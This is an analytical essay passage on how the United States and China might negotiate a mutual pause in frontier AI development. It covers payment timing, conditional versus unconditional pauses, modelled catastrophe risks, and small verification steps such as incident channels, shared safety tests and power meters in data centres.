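The timing of any payment from Washington also matters. Gan's model includes no payments between the countries, but one is easy to add. Suppose the leader gives the follower something worth 0.1, a twenty-fifth of what a joint pause is worth to each of them. If the leader pays at the start, the follower keeps the money even if it later cheats, so the payment doesn't deter cheating. It also makes the leader less willing to pay for monitoring, so the agreement fails at about month 17. If the leader instead pays at the end,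 and only if the follower has complied, the agreement lasts until about month 22.

Beijing would object that this requires it to trust Washington to deliver its concessions later, which Graylin's contacts doubted it would do. Smaller concessions after each successful inspection would be a reasonable compromise. Washington could also promise to add no new export controls during the pause, which would not involve sending China any chips. An economist quoted by The Straits Times thinks stopping the spiral of new controls is very important to China.

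### Three offers and what Beijing's answer would reveal

The West could stop without conditions, stop for as long as China did the same, or begin with something much smaller.

If China matched an unconditional pause, that would be the strongest evidence that it wanted mutual restraint. Beijing would be giving up a chance to take the lead while the West was paused, and hardly any government would do that unless it preferred mutual restraint. A failure to match would be weaker evidence of China's intentions, at least for the first few months, because Chinese leaders might not believe the pause or might want to catch up before stopping, as they did with nuclear tests. By the time their intentions were clear, the West could have lost its lead.

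If the pause continues only while China matches it, even a Chinese government that would rather lead has a reason to join, because refusing would bring a race rather than a lead. Acceptance is therefore weaker evidence of what Beijing wants. But a conditional pause is much safer to offer than an unconditional one, because it can work even if Beijing doesn't want restraint for its own sake. A refusal could mean that Beijing saw little danger or that it distrusted Washington. American negotiators could find out which by offering better proof of American compliance. If Beijing still refused mutual inspections that would let it send inspectors to American data centres on the same terms, distrust would be a poor explanation.

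In Gan's scenario, a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. A 12-month pause by the leading country alone lowers that to 29%, and a joint pause of the same length lowers it to 27%, so China's participation hardly matters in the first year. It matters in the second year, because the leader can't safely pause for longer than that alone, while a joint 24-month pause lowers the risk to 7%. These figures assume that the danger ends for everyone once one country reaches the most advanced AI. If the other country's programme stays dangerous until it gets there too, the risk with a joint 24-month pause is still 79%.

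The incident channel that the United States and China agreed in September is already a small joint measure, and others could start almost immediately. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next step was to define shared protocols for threats such as uncontrollable agents, according to Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*. In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Kyle Chan suggests starting with "selective sharing" of information about incidents, some of it already public. The two countries could also recognise each other's safety tests. Graylin cites as a precedent the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the American and Soviet navies used to avoid collisions while they remained enemies.

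Beijing's agreement to recognise tests would reveal almost nothing, because any government might agree to a measure that requires so little. Its later actions would be more informative. Chinese testers lack clear legal powers, so they may be able to examine only models that are already public, in which case recognising tests would mean little. If Beijing gave them the right to demand unreleased models and shared the results, it would be making a real concession.

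The main objection to starting with small measures is that they may never lead to limits on development. An incident channel, like the Cold War hotline, would allow the race to continue. It could even make racing more comfortable, since it would reduce the risk of a misunderstanding and let both governments claim progress. Matt Sheehan, who favours technical exchanges, points out that they would not immediately require binding restraint. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, told the same Brookings panel that arms control was the wrong framework for now, because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data to negotiate.

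Shared tests could supply some of that data, and joint studies of misbehaving models might bring the two countries closer to agreement about the risk. Exchanging incident reports would do less, especially if the reports covered only incidents already in the news. So the objection is stronger against incident reports than against shared tests or joint studies.

However, the longer a pause is delayed, the harder it becomes to police, because China will be closer to catching up. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. An agreement between two such countries could never begin at his standard monitoring cost, but it could at half that cost. The small measures most likely to lead to a limit are therefore those that make monitoring cheaper, such as a joint trial of power meters in one American and one Chinese data centre.
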